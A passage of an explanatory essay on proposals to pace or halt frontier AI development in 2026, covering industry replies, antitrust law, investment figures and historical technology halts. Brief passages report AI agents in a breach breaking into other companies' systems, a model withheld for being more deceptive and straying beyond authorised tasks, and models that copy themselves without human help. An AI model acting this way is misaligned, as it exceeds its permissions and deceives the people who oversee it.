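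The statement also won some support in Congress. On 4 August, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported in September

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Although the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, he also feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

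His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, but the other two steps needed partners.

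Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis replied quickly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply in full. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Musk's, and *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports Hassabis's.

| Who replied | What he said | What he promised |
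|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | To give independent evaluators employee-like access |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The details need refining, but the "direction is correct" | Nothing specific |

All three supported the idea, but only Altman took on an obligation, the same one Amodei had already accepted. In these replies, none of them accepted a limit on how fast a company could improve its models. Evaluators inside a company could report whether it was keeping to such a limit, but no limit existed yet.

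Musk's support is the hardest to take at face value because, according to Semafor, he helped persuade the White House in May to postpone an executive order on powerful new AI models. The order would have created some oversight but no official licensing system. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order, so Altman's reply in September is at least consistent with his company's reported position.

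Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that capabilities must not get ahead of safety and that Amodei's proposal was worth considering, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times. It also describes an essay by two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who criticized OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because people could follow less of its reasoning. They thought that competition might weaken companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation could help. But they also thought that developers could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent, which is a condition on design rather than speed.

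### Why an agreement might be illegal

Joint slowdowns are risky under American antitrust law. A company can decide on its own to release fewer products or improve them more slowly. If it agrees with its competitors to do so, it may be breaking the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade, because cartels also limit output by agreement. A public offer to slow down if others do closely resembles an invitation to form a cartel.

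Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver. Governments would only have to permit the companies' safety talks, not join them. Constantin points out that the European Union could not easily do the same, since it abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

Within about a week, four consumers had sued. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The complaint does not prove that the companies had an agreement,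 and the weak commitments in their September replies suggest that they had little more than a shared opinion.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for a waiver "a ruse", though they also proposed a way to organize safety talks without one. A waiver would be hard to keep narrow, because limiting how fast rivals improve their products limits competition, whatever the purpose.

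A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of the problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other. AI companies therefore have a point when they say they need Washington's help to slow down together, although existing law does not stop any of them from slowing down alone.

### Trump's refusal and objections from the industry

President Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, telling reporters in Ireland that the US was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

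He thinks that the prize for winning is very large and that the danger is close to zero. In the payoff tables, anyone who believes both will prefer to race even if the rival would stop, so no promise from China could change that choice. Evidence of danger might change it, since his refusal depends on a judgement about AI that could be wrong or that a later president might not share.

Grech adds that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the proposal against Trump by 17 September. Three days of silence is weak evidence, but a company that badly wanted Washington's help might have been expected to argue for it.

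Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also opposed a slowdown. At a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, where Amodei repeated his call, Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quotes the Guardian. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it would lose sales if a slowdown reduced demand for chips. If the main developers agreed to train more slowly, they would not need Nvidia to join them, and its objections would matter only through its influence on politicians and investors.

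### What the US and China agreed on

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in May and in September, when Xi made a state visit to the US. Around the time of that visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed these steps in November.

A hotline lets one government warn the other about an accident, such as AI agents escaping and attacking foreign companies, before the other mistakes it for a deliberate attack. It does not slow AI development, and it is much less than the verification work the Institute for Progress had recommended in August. Still, regular incident reports could give both governments better evidence about the danger, and the lack of such evidence is one reason Trump is not considering a joint slowdown.

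The Chinese side of a possible bargain is less clear. The Fudan University centre concluded that both countries would have to take part, so, as in Anthropic's offer, each side's restraint would depend on the other's. But this conclusion came from scholars and does not commit the Chinese government. Amodei's plan would also keep the US controls on chip exports, which make a joint slowdown harder to agree on.

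Within the US, the government moved towards the first of Amodei's steps while rejecting the slowdown they were meant to serve. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. At the end of November he proposed federal legislation based on five principles:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
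- embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing the frontier.

By the start of December, the two governments had taken steps towards a channel for discussing accidents, and the leading American companies had talked about pacing. The US government still opposed a slowdown, and a coordinated slowdown still depended on rules that Congress had not passed.

### Whether the companies chose conditions that nobody could meet

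The news site gentic.news argued that making a slowdown conditional on global coordination lets AI companies support it in principle "while knowing the practical conditions are unlikely to be met". The companies would gain a reputation for responsibility while carrying on as before.

Anthropic's history gives this charge some support. The company dropped a commitment that did not depend on its rivals when its models were becoming dangerous enough for the commitment to matter. It then made an offer that depended on verification systems nobody had built, without saying what would trigger a pause.

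David Karpf, who has long criticized the public writing of technology executives, doubts that Amodei's good intentions can make up for his interests. He pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the sale of the company's shares to the public. He also attacked the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, while the evaluators Amodei proposed have no such power behind them.

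That weakness is serious but not quite fatal. Constantin reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and the right to publish what they found. A company could lose customers, employees or political support over an embarrassing report, which is a kind of penalty. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also remove them, so the arrangement would work much better if a law required the access.

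Karpf also observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. Amodei openly wrote that a coordinated strategy would give companies time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leader might want a slowdown that preserved its position, but the offer could still be sincere, because a company that cared about both safety and its lead would make the same offer. The condition that others slow down too shows that Anthropic did not want to accept the full disadvantage of slowing down alone, but not how much disadvantage it would accept.

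A better test of these offers is whether the company makes its conditions easier to meet over time, which it would have no reason to do if it wanted an excuse not to slow down. In June Anthropic wanted developers in several countries to stop at the same time, with verification. By September Amodei had divided the problem into steps, the first of which needed nobody else's cooperation and the second no agreement with China. This is evidence against the charge that the offer is an excuse, although the first step also slows development least.

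The gentic.news article suggested its own test, whether any frontier developer would pause training by itself in 2026. According to Altman, OpenAI did so in July after its agents broke into other companies. In November, Anthropic disclosed a training delay. The claim that companies would never slow down without their rivals is therefore false. But an accident on that scale would give any company a reason to stop and investigate, so OpenAI's pause is little evidence of whether it would slow down over a danger that had not yet appeared.

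In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. He also points out that by trying to lead, Anthropic pushes other companies to race harder, which no offer to slow down can undo. Rivals have to weigh Anthropic's offer against its progress, which they can see more clearly.

The evidence fits companies that would prefer a joint slowdown, would accept modest disadvantages to encourage one and want to avoid falling behind. It doesn't fit the idea that they are only pretending to want a slowdown, but it gives little reason to think they would give up their competitive position. It still matters for the claim that AI cannot be stopped, because a joint slowdown requires companies to follow common rules rather than sacrifice themselves.

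### Why withholding a model is different from slowing research

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

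This decision required a sacrifice from OpenAI and did not depend on what any rival did. It shows that a safety standard can stop a leading company from selling a new model in the middle of a race. But a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers did not wait long for a replacement. The decision is also poor evidence that OpenAI's research slowed.

A company usually trains a model, tests it and then decides whether to sell it. Withholding the model affects only the sale. The researchers keep what they learned from training it and can start on its successor immediately. They may even have more computing power to do so, because the chips that would have served customers are free for other work.

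An unreleased model can also do research itself, which may speed up the development of the next model. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available to selected organizations, the company polled 130 members of its research teams about working with the model. The median respondent estimated that it let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true effect was somewhat smaller.

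Withholding a model can slow the field indirectly. The company loses revenue that might have paid for more research. Rivals feel less pressure to release something better, and they cannot train their own models on the withheld model's outputs. These effects could be important if companies withheld models for a year or more, but they are probably small if the company releases a replacement within weeks.

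The distinction also matters for reading the September replies. The Chinese report on Legg described Amodei's proposal as a slower release of frontier models without a complete stop to research. Amodei had asked for more, writing that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models' capabilities. A company could delay every release by six months and keep improving its private models at full speed. The public would have more time to prepare for each model, but the gap between public and private models would grow.

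For this reason, Amodei wanted evaluators to examine how companies train their models as well as the finished products. His proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement also targets research. If companies kept to it, their internal models would improve more slowly, but outsiders couldn't see that from release dates.

### How forecasts of a pause changed

Amodei became much more hopeful about slowing AI down during 2026. In January he rejected even a substantial slowdown, but in September he proposed one, and in November he asked for laws to govern it. His view of a global pause changed little. He first saw no way to persuade China to join, and later called its chance of joining "very low".

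His colleagues Favaro and Clark were slightly more open to the possibility, writing in June that a verified pause was not "necessarily impossible in principle". That phrase is about whether a pause could happen, not whether it will. Forecasts without numbers are also hard to compare or score. "Very low" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a pause is worth working for.

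Garekar forecast that major legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident. The Hugging Face breach was serious enough to make OpenAI pause its training and to help persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down, but it did not persuade Trump. Either his threshold for what counts as serious is much higher than theirs, or he would need to see an incident that hurt people.

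## How investment and dependence make a halt costlier

A president who took the dangers of AI seriously would still have to weigh the cost of stopping its development. The third premise of the argument that AI cannot be stopped is that companies have invested so much in AI, and so many people depend on it, that they will resist a halt. This premise describes technological momentum, which the figures for 2026 show is growing fast. But the cost of a halt depends heavily on whether companies may keep selling their existing models.

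### How spending turns into dependence

Companies first commit money to data centres. By the end of October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total consists of $1.3 trillion in future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in orders for things like equipment and energy. Alphabet's commitments were nearly eight times as large as a year earlier.

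The total is only a rough measure of spending on AI. It includes consumer hardware at Meta and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon but excludes existing leases and debt, as noted in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese report of the same count.

In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put expected spending for 2026 alone at $745 billion. Bloomberg later forecast that six big cloud companies would spend over $850 billion on AI projects that year, 83% more than in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026).

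Even very profitable companies cannot pay for this out of their earnings. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their businesses bring in. Technology companies had issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds by 12 October, more than any industry outside finance. Data centre developers with weaker credit had sold another $43 billion of high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because default is more likely.

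Borrowers and tenants then need revenue, and often growing revenue, to make their payments. Anthropic owes $900.9 billion under purchase and lease agreements that run until 2045, mostly for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If revenue stayed at that rate, it would total about $67 billion a year, less than the $70.7 billion due.

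Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, enough to cover the gap for a while, but about half of its $900.9 billion in commitments falls due before the end of 2030. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

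Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November and went public two days later. In October, investors had told its banks that a fair value for the company might be $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. SpaceX, which also has an AI business, had raised a record $86.2 billion in its initial public offering earlier in the year, according to 凤凰网.

The founders keep control through a special class of share, so the new shareholders can't easily vote for faster development. But the new shareholders can sell, which makes it harder for Anthropic to raise money and reduces the value of its employees' shares. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Amodei has asked for a legal limit on how fast recursive self-improvement proceeds. The two positions are compatible if the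 limit applies to every developer, but they give Anthropic a strong reason to oppose a limit that applies only to some.

Many people own shares in AI companies without having chosen to. Estimates of AI's share of the US stock market vary with the definition:

| What the estimate counts | Share of the market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of the largest companies exposed to AI | More than a third of the S&P 500 | Council on Foreign Relations |
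| Shares "tied to the AI narrative" | Roughly 40% | Axios |
| 41 companies related to AI, including eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment | 48.68% of the S&P 500 | Bianco |

*The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) gives the first figure, and *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) gives the last. All three figures probably overstate how much depends on AI alone, since the eight companies include Apple and Tesla, and utilities sell most of their electricity to other customers. Bloomberg's review of more than 70 pension funds found that they had about 44% of their stock investments, or $610 billion, in technology.

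The building boom also supports the US economy. An 83% rise to $850 billion is an increase of about $385 billion, or roughly 1.2% of an economy of just over $30 trillion. The economy usually grows by 2% to 3% a year after inflation, so on a crude comparison AI would account for about half of all growth. The true share is probably much smaller, because some of the building is abroad, imported chips don't count towards US output, and part of the increase reflects higher prices.

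Users depend on AI more directly. ChatGPT alone had over a billion monthly users by June, and about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage.

A halt would meet opposition from many people who have no opinion about superintelligence. A turbine maker would lose orders, a pension fund would lose value, and a government would collect less tax. Most of them could lobby against a halt to protect their income without believing that AI is safe.

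### Which costs are reasons to continue

Some of the money in these figures is a sunk cost, which nobody can recover, so it is no reason to continue. If a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre, that money is gone whether or not it trains another model there. The same goes for most of the $1 trillion that Morales says big technology companies had already spent. But past spending leaves behind buildings and chips that are cheap to keep using, so selling AI from a finished data centre can make sense even if building it was a mistake.

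Future obligations matter more, because a halt could remove the income a company planned to pay them with. The company would then have to renegotiate or default, and its lenders and landlords would share the loss. But some commitments are less firm than they look. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, says that either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their $1.25 billion-a-month contract with 90 days' notice.

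Obligations also overstate what a halt would cost society. If Meta backed out of leasing an unbuilt data centre, the developer would lose the rent, but the land, labour and electricity would be free for other uses. Society's losses would come from specialized chips with no other use, workers who could not quickly find other jobs, and useful AI that nobody developed.

Switching costs are the money and effort users would need to go back to other ways of working. They are small for someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, and large for a company that has dismissed its accountants and would have to hire new ones. But users bear these costs only if a halt takes away the models they rely on. If a halt stops only the training of stronger models, users lose the improvements they were hoping for but can otherwise carry on as before.

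### A data centre when training stops

Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre and rents half of it to developers for training models and half for running them for customers. Then a law stops the training of stronger models but lets companies go on selling existing ones. The table gives the owner's yearly accounts in billions of dollars, using invented figures:

| | Before the halt | After, with the training half empty | After, with most of it rented for running models |
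|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for training | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rent for running models | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Electricity and staff | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Debt payments | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Profit** | **1.1** | **−0.2** | **0.3** |

The table omits the original $10 billion because it is the same in every column. Revenue from running existing models continues. With half the building empty, the owner loses $0.2 billion a year, but it would lose more by closing because it would still owe $1.5 billion. In the last column, demand for existing models has grown enough to fill most of the empty half, though at lower rents because other owners also have spare chips.

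The share price does much worse. A simple way to value a company is

price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − expected growth).

If investors require a return of 10% a year and expect profits to grow by 6%, a profit of $1.1 billion makes the company worth 1.1 ÷ 0.04 = $27.5 billion. If the halt ends the growth without touching the profit, the value falls to 1.1 ÷ 0.10 = $11 billion. Shareholders lose 60% of their money even though the business earns as much as before. If profit also falls to $0.3 billion, the company is worth $3 billion. (The formula treats profits as lasting forever, which is generous to a building full of chips that will soon be out of date.)

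A halt on training new models could destroy trillions of dollars of share value while most people's use of AI continued unchanged. The loss would hurt pension funds, and shareholders would fight to prevent it. But much of the lost value would be profits that investors had expected from models that had not yet been built.

A developer might even make more money at first during a halt. In the first half of 2026, Kahn reports, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the whole computing bill lower, at $8.9 billion, but agrees that most of it went to research. A halt would make much of that research unnecessary, though Anthropic would still owe for computing power it had promised to buy. Its customers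 would have no stronger model to switch to if its rivals had to stop too, but a company that stopped alone could lose customers to rivals with stronger models.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

A halt that is affordable this year may not be affordable later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper published in August, asks which developments would prevent governments from restraining AI if they came to want to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He starts from a plan in which countries ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and inspect each other. He then describes 15 ways in which the plan could fail, in four groups:

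| What goes wrong | Examples | Barnett's judgement of whether governments could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| They lose track of chips | Smuggling, or chip factories in many more countries | Difficult in two cases, possible in one |
| Limits on training stop working | Better training methods, or training spread over many small sites | Almost impossible in two cases, difficult in two |
| Somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous model | A developer trains it, the model leaks, or it runs and copies itself without human help | Almost impossible in all three |
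| Restraint becomes politically unacceptable | Public dependence, company lobbying, or a refusal to allow inspections | Possible in three cases, difficult in two |

Barnett counts public dependence among the difficult cases. He argues that as the economy, armed forces and daily life rely more on AI, restraint will do more visible harm, even if the risks of continuing are greater. He expects investors to have put large sums into projects that pay off only if AI keeps improving. People may also grow attached to AI companions or hope for medical breakthroughs, though job losses and misuse could turn them against AI. He says dependence and company influence worsen each other, since a company that more people rely on can lobby more effectively.

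The paper is a conceptual argument with no new data. It cites evidence that chips are spreading and training methods improving, but it does not measure how dependent people are on AI or how much that would weaken support for a halt. The polls give some reason to doubt that dependence would weaken support, since most frequent users of AI still want more regulation. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie and concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable when preparation requires few resources, as with tracking chips, but the same uncertainty means that nobody knows how quickly the opportunity for a halt is disappearing.

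Barnett's most useful point is that restraint is much easier before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of the most advanced chips, while running it takes only a few. His plan would let people go on using the safer models that already existed. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control who runs it across far more computers. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, they might have to switch them off.

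Withdrawing the models already on sale would also end the rent that the data centre in the example earns from running them. Users would face switching costs that a halt on training alone spares them. A halt can be limited to training, and so cost less, only while the models on sale are safe enough to keep.

### Why heavy spending also makes the industry vulnerable

Although investment creates resistance to a halt, it has also made one easier to enforce. Barnett notes that relatively few sites hold most of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors could monitor both those sites and the few factories that make the best chips. The same computing power would be far harder for a government to police if it were spread across millions of offices. But the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, so this advantage may not last.

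Companies that depend on growth are also exposed to any news that threatens it. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.36% in its worst day since April 2025. Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that about $3 trillion of market value had disappeared by the afternoon, with Nvidia down almost 9%. Gioino and the Council on Foreign Relations link the fall to the local votes against data centres and the success of Democrats who wanted to limit them.

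If investors had been certain that nothing could slow AI, those votes should have mattered little to them. Investors with a great deal of money at stake evidently priced in some chance that politicians would succeed. The evidence is imperfect, because some technology companies had also reported weak earnings, and shares had risen the day after the election, when the results were already known. Investors may also have feared higher costs for particular companies rather than slower AI.

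The same fall shows why politicians might hesitate. If the prospect of limits on data centres can take trillions of dollars off people's savings, a government that proposed a halt would expect worse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the damage could spread as people who feel poorer spend less, companies lose revenue, and some cut jobs. In one scenario in S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025), the US technology sector loses 2.5 million jobs when an AI bubble ends.

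But a fall in AI shares need not bring down everything else. *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker* (Sohn, 2026) reports that in October the S&P 500 fell about 1%, while a version that weights all its companies equally rose about 5%. On 5 November itself, four of the index's 11 sectors were up. A government might limit the harm by announcing a halt well in advance, so that companies could stop signing leases before they had to stop training.

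### Whether a market fall would slow development

AI development might also slow without any law if investors lost confidence in it. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* argues that, on any conventional model, AI is attracting far more money than it could reasonably return. Some investors accept this because they are betting on AI that can do anything a person can, but pension funds and listed companies need ordinary profits.

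The economist Tyler Cowen disagrees that a crash would matter much. Asked in August what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much", though he said economic and political circumstances would affect the exact speed. He was not especially worried by an AI-focused hedge fund's loss of $35 billion in two weeks in July.

That loss shows why share prices are a poor guide to AI development. When a share falls, its owner loses money, but the company's chips keep working. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, argues that AI would slow a lot if investment in computing power fell sharply and stayed down, but that shares could crash without such a fall in investment. A company with $131 billion, as Anthropic had, can keep training models for some time after investors stop funding it.

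*Finance and AI timelines*, an online discussion, considers what would happen if money ran short. One argument is that investors would demand profits, and developers would move staff and chips from research to products. The reply is that Google was already at or near the front of the race and could pay for research out of its other businesses. That reply became weaker when Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative. Alphabet could still cut back construction and remain profitable, but it would then be slowing down, as the first argument predicts. Smaller developers that depend on borrowing would have to cut back first.

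The effect of a crash on AI development also depends on its cause. In *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026), the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns that progress could stall because of an unforeseen difficulty, and that a financial crash might follow, since investors expect steady advances. In that case, AI progress would have slowed before the market fell. If rising interest rates caused the crash instead, the technology would be as promising as before, and investment would probably return.

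A crash could also change what governments do. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that campaigners should press for restrictions while the industry is weak, instead of waiting until it has more autonomous AI. A poorer industry would have less to spend on lobbying, and a halt would cost shareholders less once they had stopped expecting rapid growth. But a government facing job losses might prefer to rescue the industry. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and pay for AI research that companies stop funding. This research would be for public purposes and might not include stronger frontier models, but the chips would still be there for anyone who wanted to train such models when money returned.

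## Technologies that were halted, and whether AI resembles them

Many earlier technologies also had money, jobs and habits behind them. Governments and scientists have stopped or held back several valuable technologies, some of them for decades, so the record is more mixed than some people suggest when they conclude that useful technologies always get built in the end. But most of the technologies that were stopped or held back had substitutes, or offered gains that were small, slow or hard for any one company to keep. AI is expected to bring large gains soon, and the companies building it expect to keep much of the profit.

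### The argument that useful technologies always arrive

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, has published one of the boldest versions of this argument. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival. (This is Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.)

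Part of their evidence is that inventors often reach the same idea at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the US and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that developed separately also produced similar inventions and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and cities on street grids, after more than 10,000 years without contact with Europe.

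Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, since the world would have had Gray's telephone if Bell had given up. But it is weak evidence about whether a society can stop a technology, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone. The Aztec comparison includes the similarities but omits steel, ocean-going ships and carts, which the Aztecs lacked. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines but had no large animals to pull a cart.

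Inventions can also arrive long after they become possible. Katja Grace, in her essay for AI Impacts, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay shows that great need isn't always enough to produce a technology quickly, but it doesn't show that people can stop one on purpose, because nobody chose the delay.

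Barnett and his co-founders know the usual counterexamples. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams supply electricity at a similar price. They suggest nuclear weapons as a better test, since no alternative is as powerful and many countries built them. They conclude, more narrowly than the stream comparison suggests, that people may manage to delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, but will not forgo it.

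This narrower claim is harder to refute, partly because it risks being circular. Whenever a country gives up a technology, one can say that the advantage must not have been overwhelming. A fair test needs an estimate of the advantage that doesn't depend on what the country decided.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated a related idea more carefully. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The condition concerns research in general, so it would still hold under a ban on AI alone, and progress in other fields might eventually make AI so easy to build that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

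Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, for example because of a permanent ban on superintelligence. If the conjecture is true, it is a reason to doubt that a halt could be permanent. But it sets no date, so someone can accept it and still expect a halt to last a century. It therefore gives hardly any reason to doubt that a pause could work.

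The order in which technologies arrive also matters, even if all of them arrive eventually. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people can influence this order, for example by developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany ran 37 reactors from 1961 onward, and at their peak they supplied 30% of its electricity, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026). The Greens campaigned against them for decades, and many more Germans turned against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed in 2000 to phase it out. Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but she reversed that policy after a tsunami caused the meltdown at Fukushima in Japan a few months later.

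In June 2011, 85% of the German parliament voted to close every nuclear plant by 2022, according to Brussels Signal's *Majority of Germans want return to nuclear power, survey says* (2025). A safety commission had found no problem with keeping the plants open, but Chancellor Angela Merkel followed an ethics commission that wanted them closed. Germany shut down eight reactors immediately and the last three in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*.

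Public opinion helped bring about Germany's nuclear phase-out, which continued after public support for it fell. Three months after Fukushima, 54% of Germans backed Merkel's response, but only a third thought the final closures were right when they happened, according to Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023). In another poll from the month of the closures, reported in Clean Energy Wire's *Two thirds of Germans against shutting down last nuclear power plants*, 26% wanted a complete phase-out, 32% wanted the reactors to run for a limited time longer and 33% wanted them to run indefinitely. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the closures by only three and a half months, according to OSW's *It is official*.

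A halt can evidently gain momentum too. Once a law is in force and engineers have begun dismantling reactors, the people who want to restart them have to make the case. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he regretted Germany's exit from nuclear power but could not undo it. Former plant managers disagreed, and told the government in June that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The obstacle is at least partly political, because Merz would need the votes of the far-right AfD, a party he refuses to work with, according to DW.

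*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution as more fossil fuel was burned. That is around 0.1% to 0.2% of the German economy. A country can bear a loss of that size for a long time, but the loss from forgoing advanced AI could be far larger.

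Germany also gave up nuclear power on its own, while France still runs 57 reactors and the technology remained available to anyone who wanted it. Other countries copied Germany for a while. In 2024 a Spanish clean energy industry representative defended Spain's planned reactor closures by saying "We are following them", according to Heatmap's *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). At the end of November 2026 Spanish voters elected parties that favour nuclear power, though mainly for other reasons.

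### Supersonic airliners

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy committed the US to building a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde together, and the Soviet Union had a project too. Supporters warned that the US would lose its lead in aviation without its own. Congress ended the funding anyway in March 1971, the Senate by 51 votes to 46, after the government had spent close to $1 billion.

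Noise was one of the main objections to the US project to build a supersonic airliner. In 1964 the government tested how people would react by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, causing 1,253 sonic booms in six months. By the end, 27% of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Environmental groups and critics of the cost joined forces against the project, and in 1973 the US banned civil supersonic flight over land.

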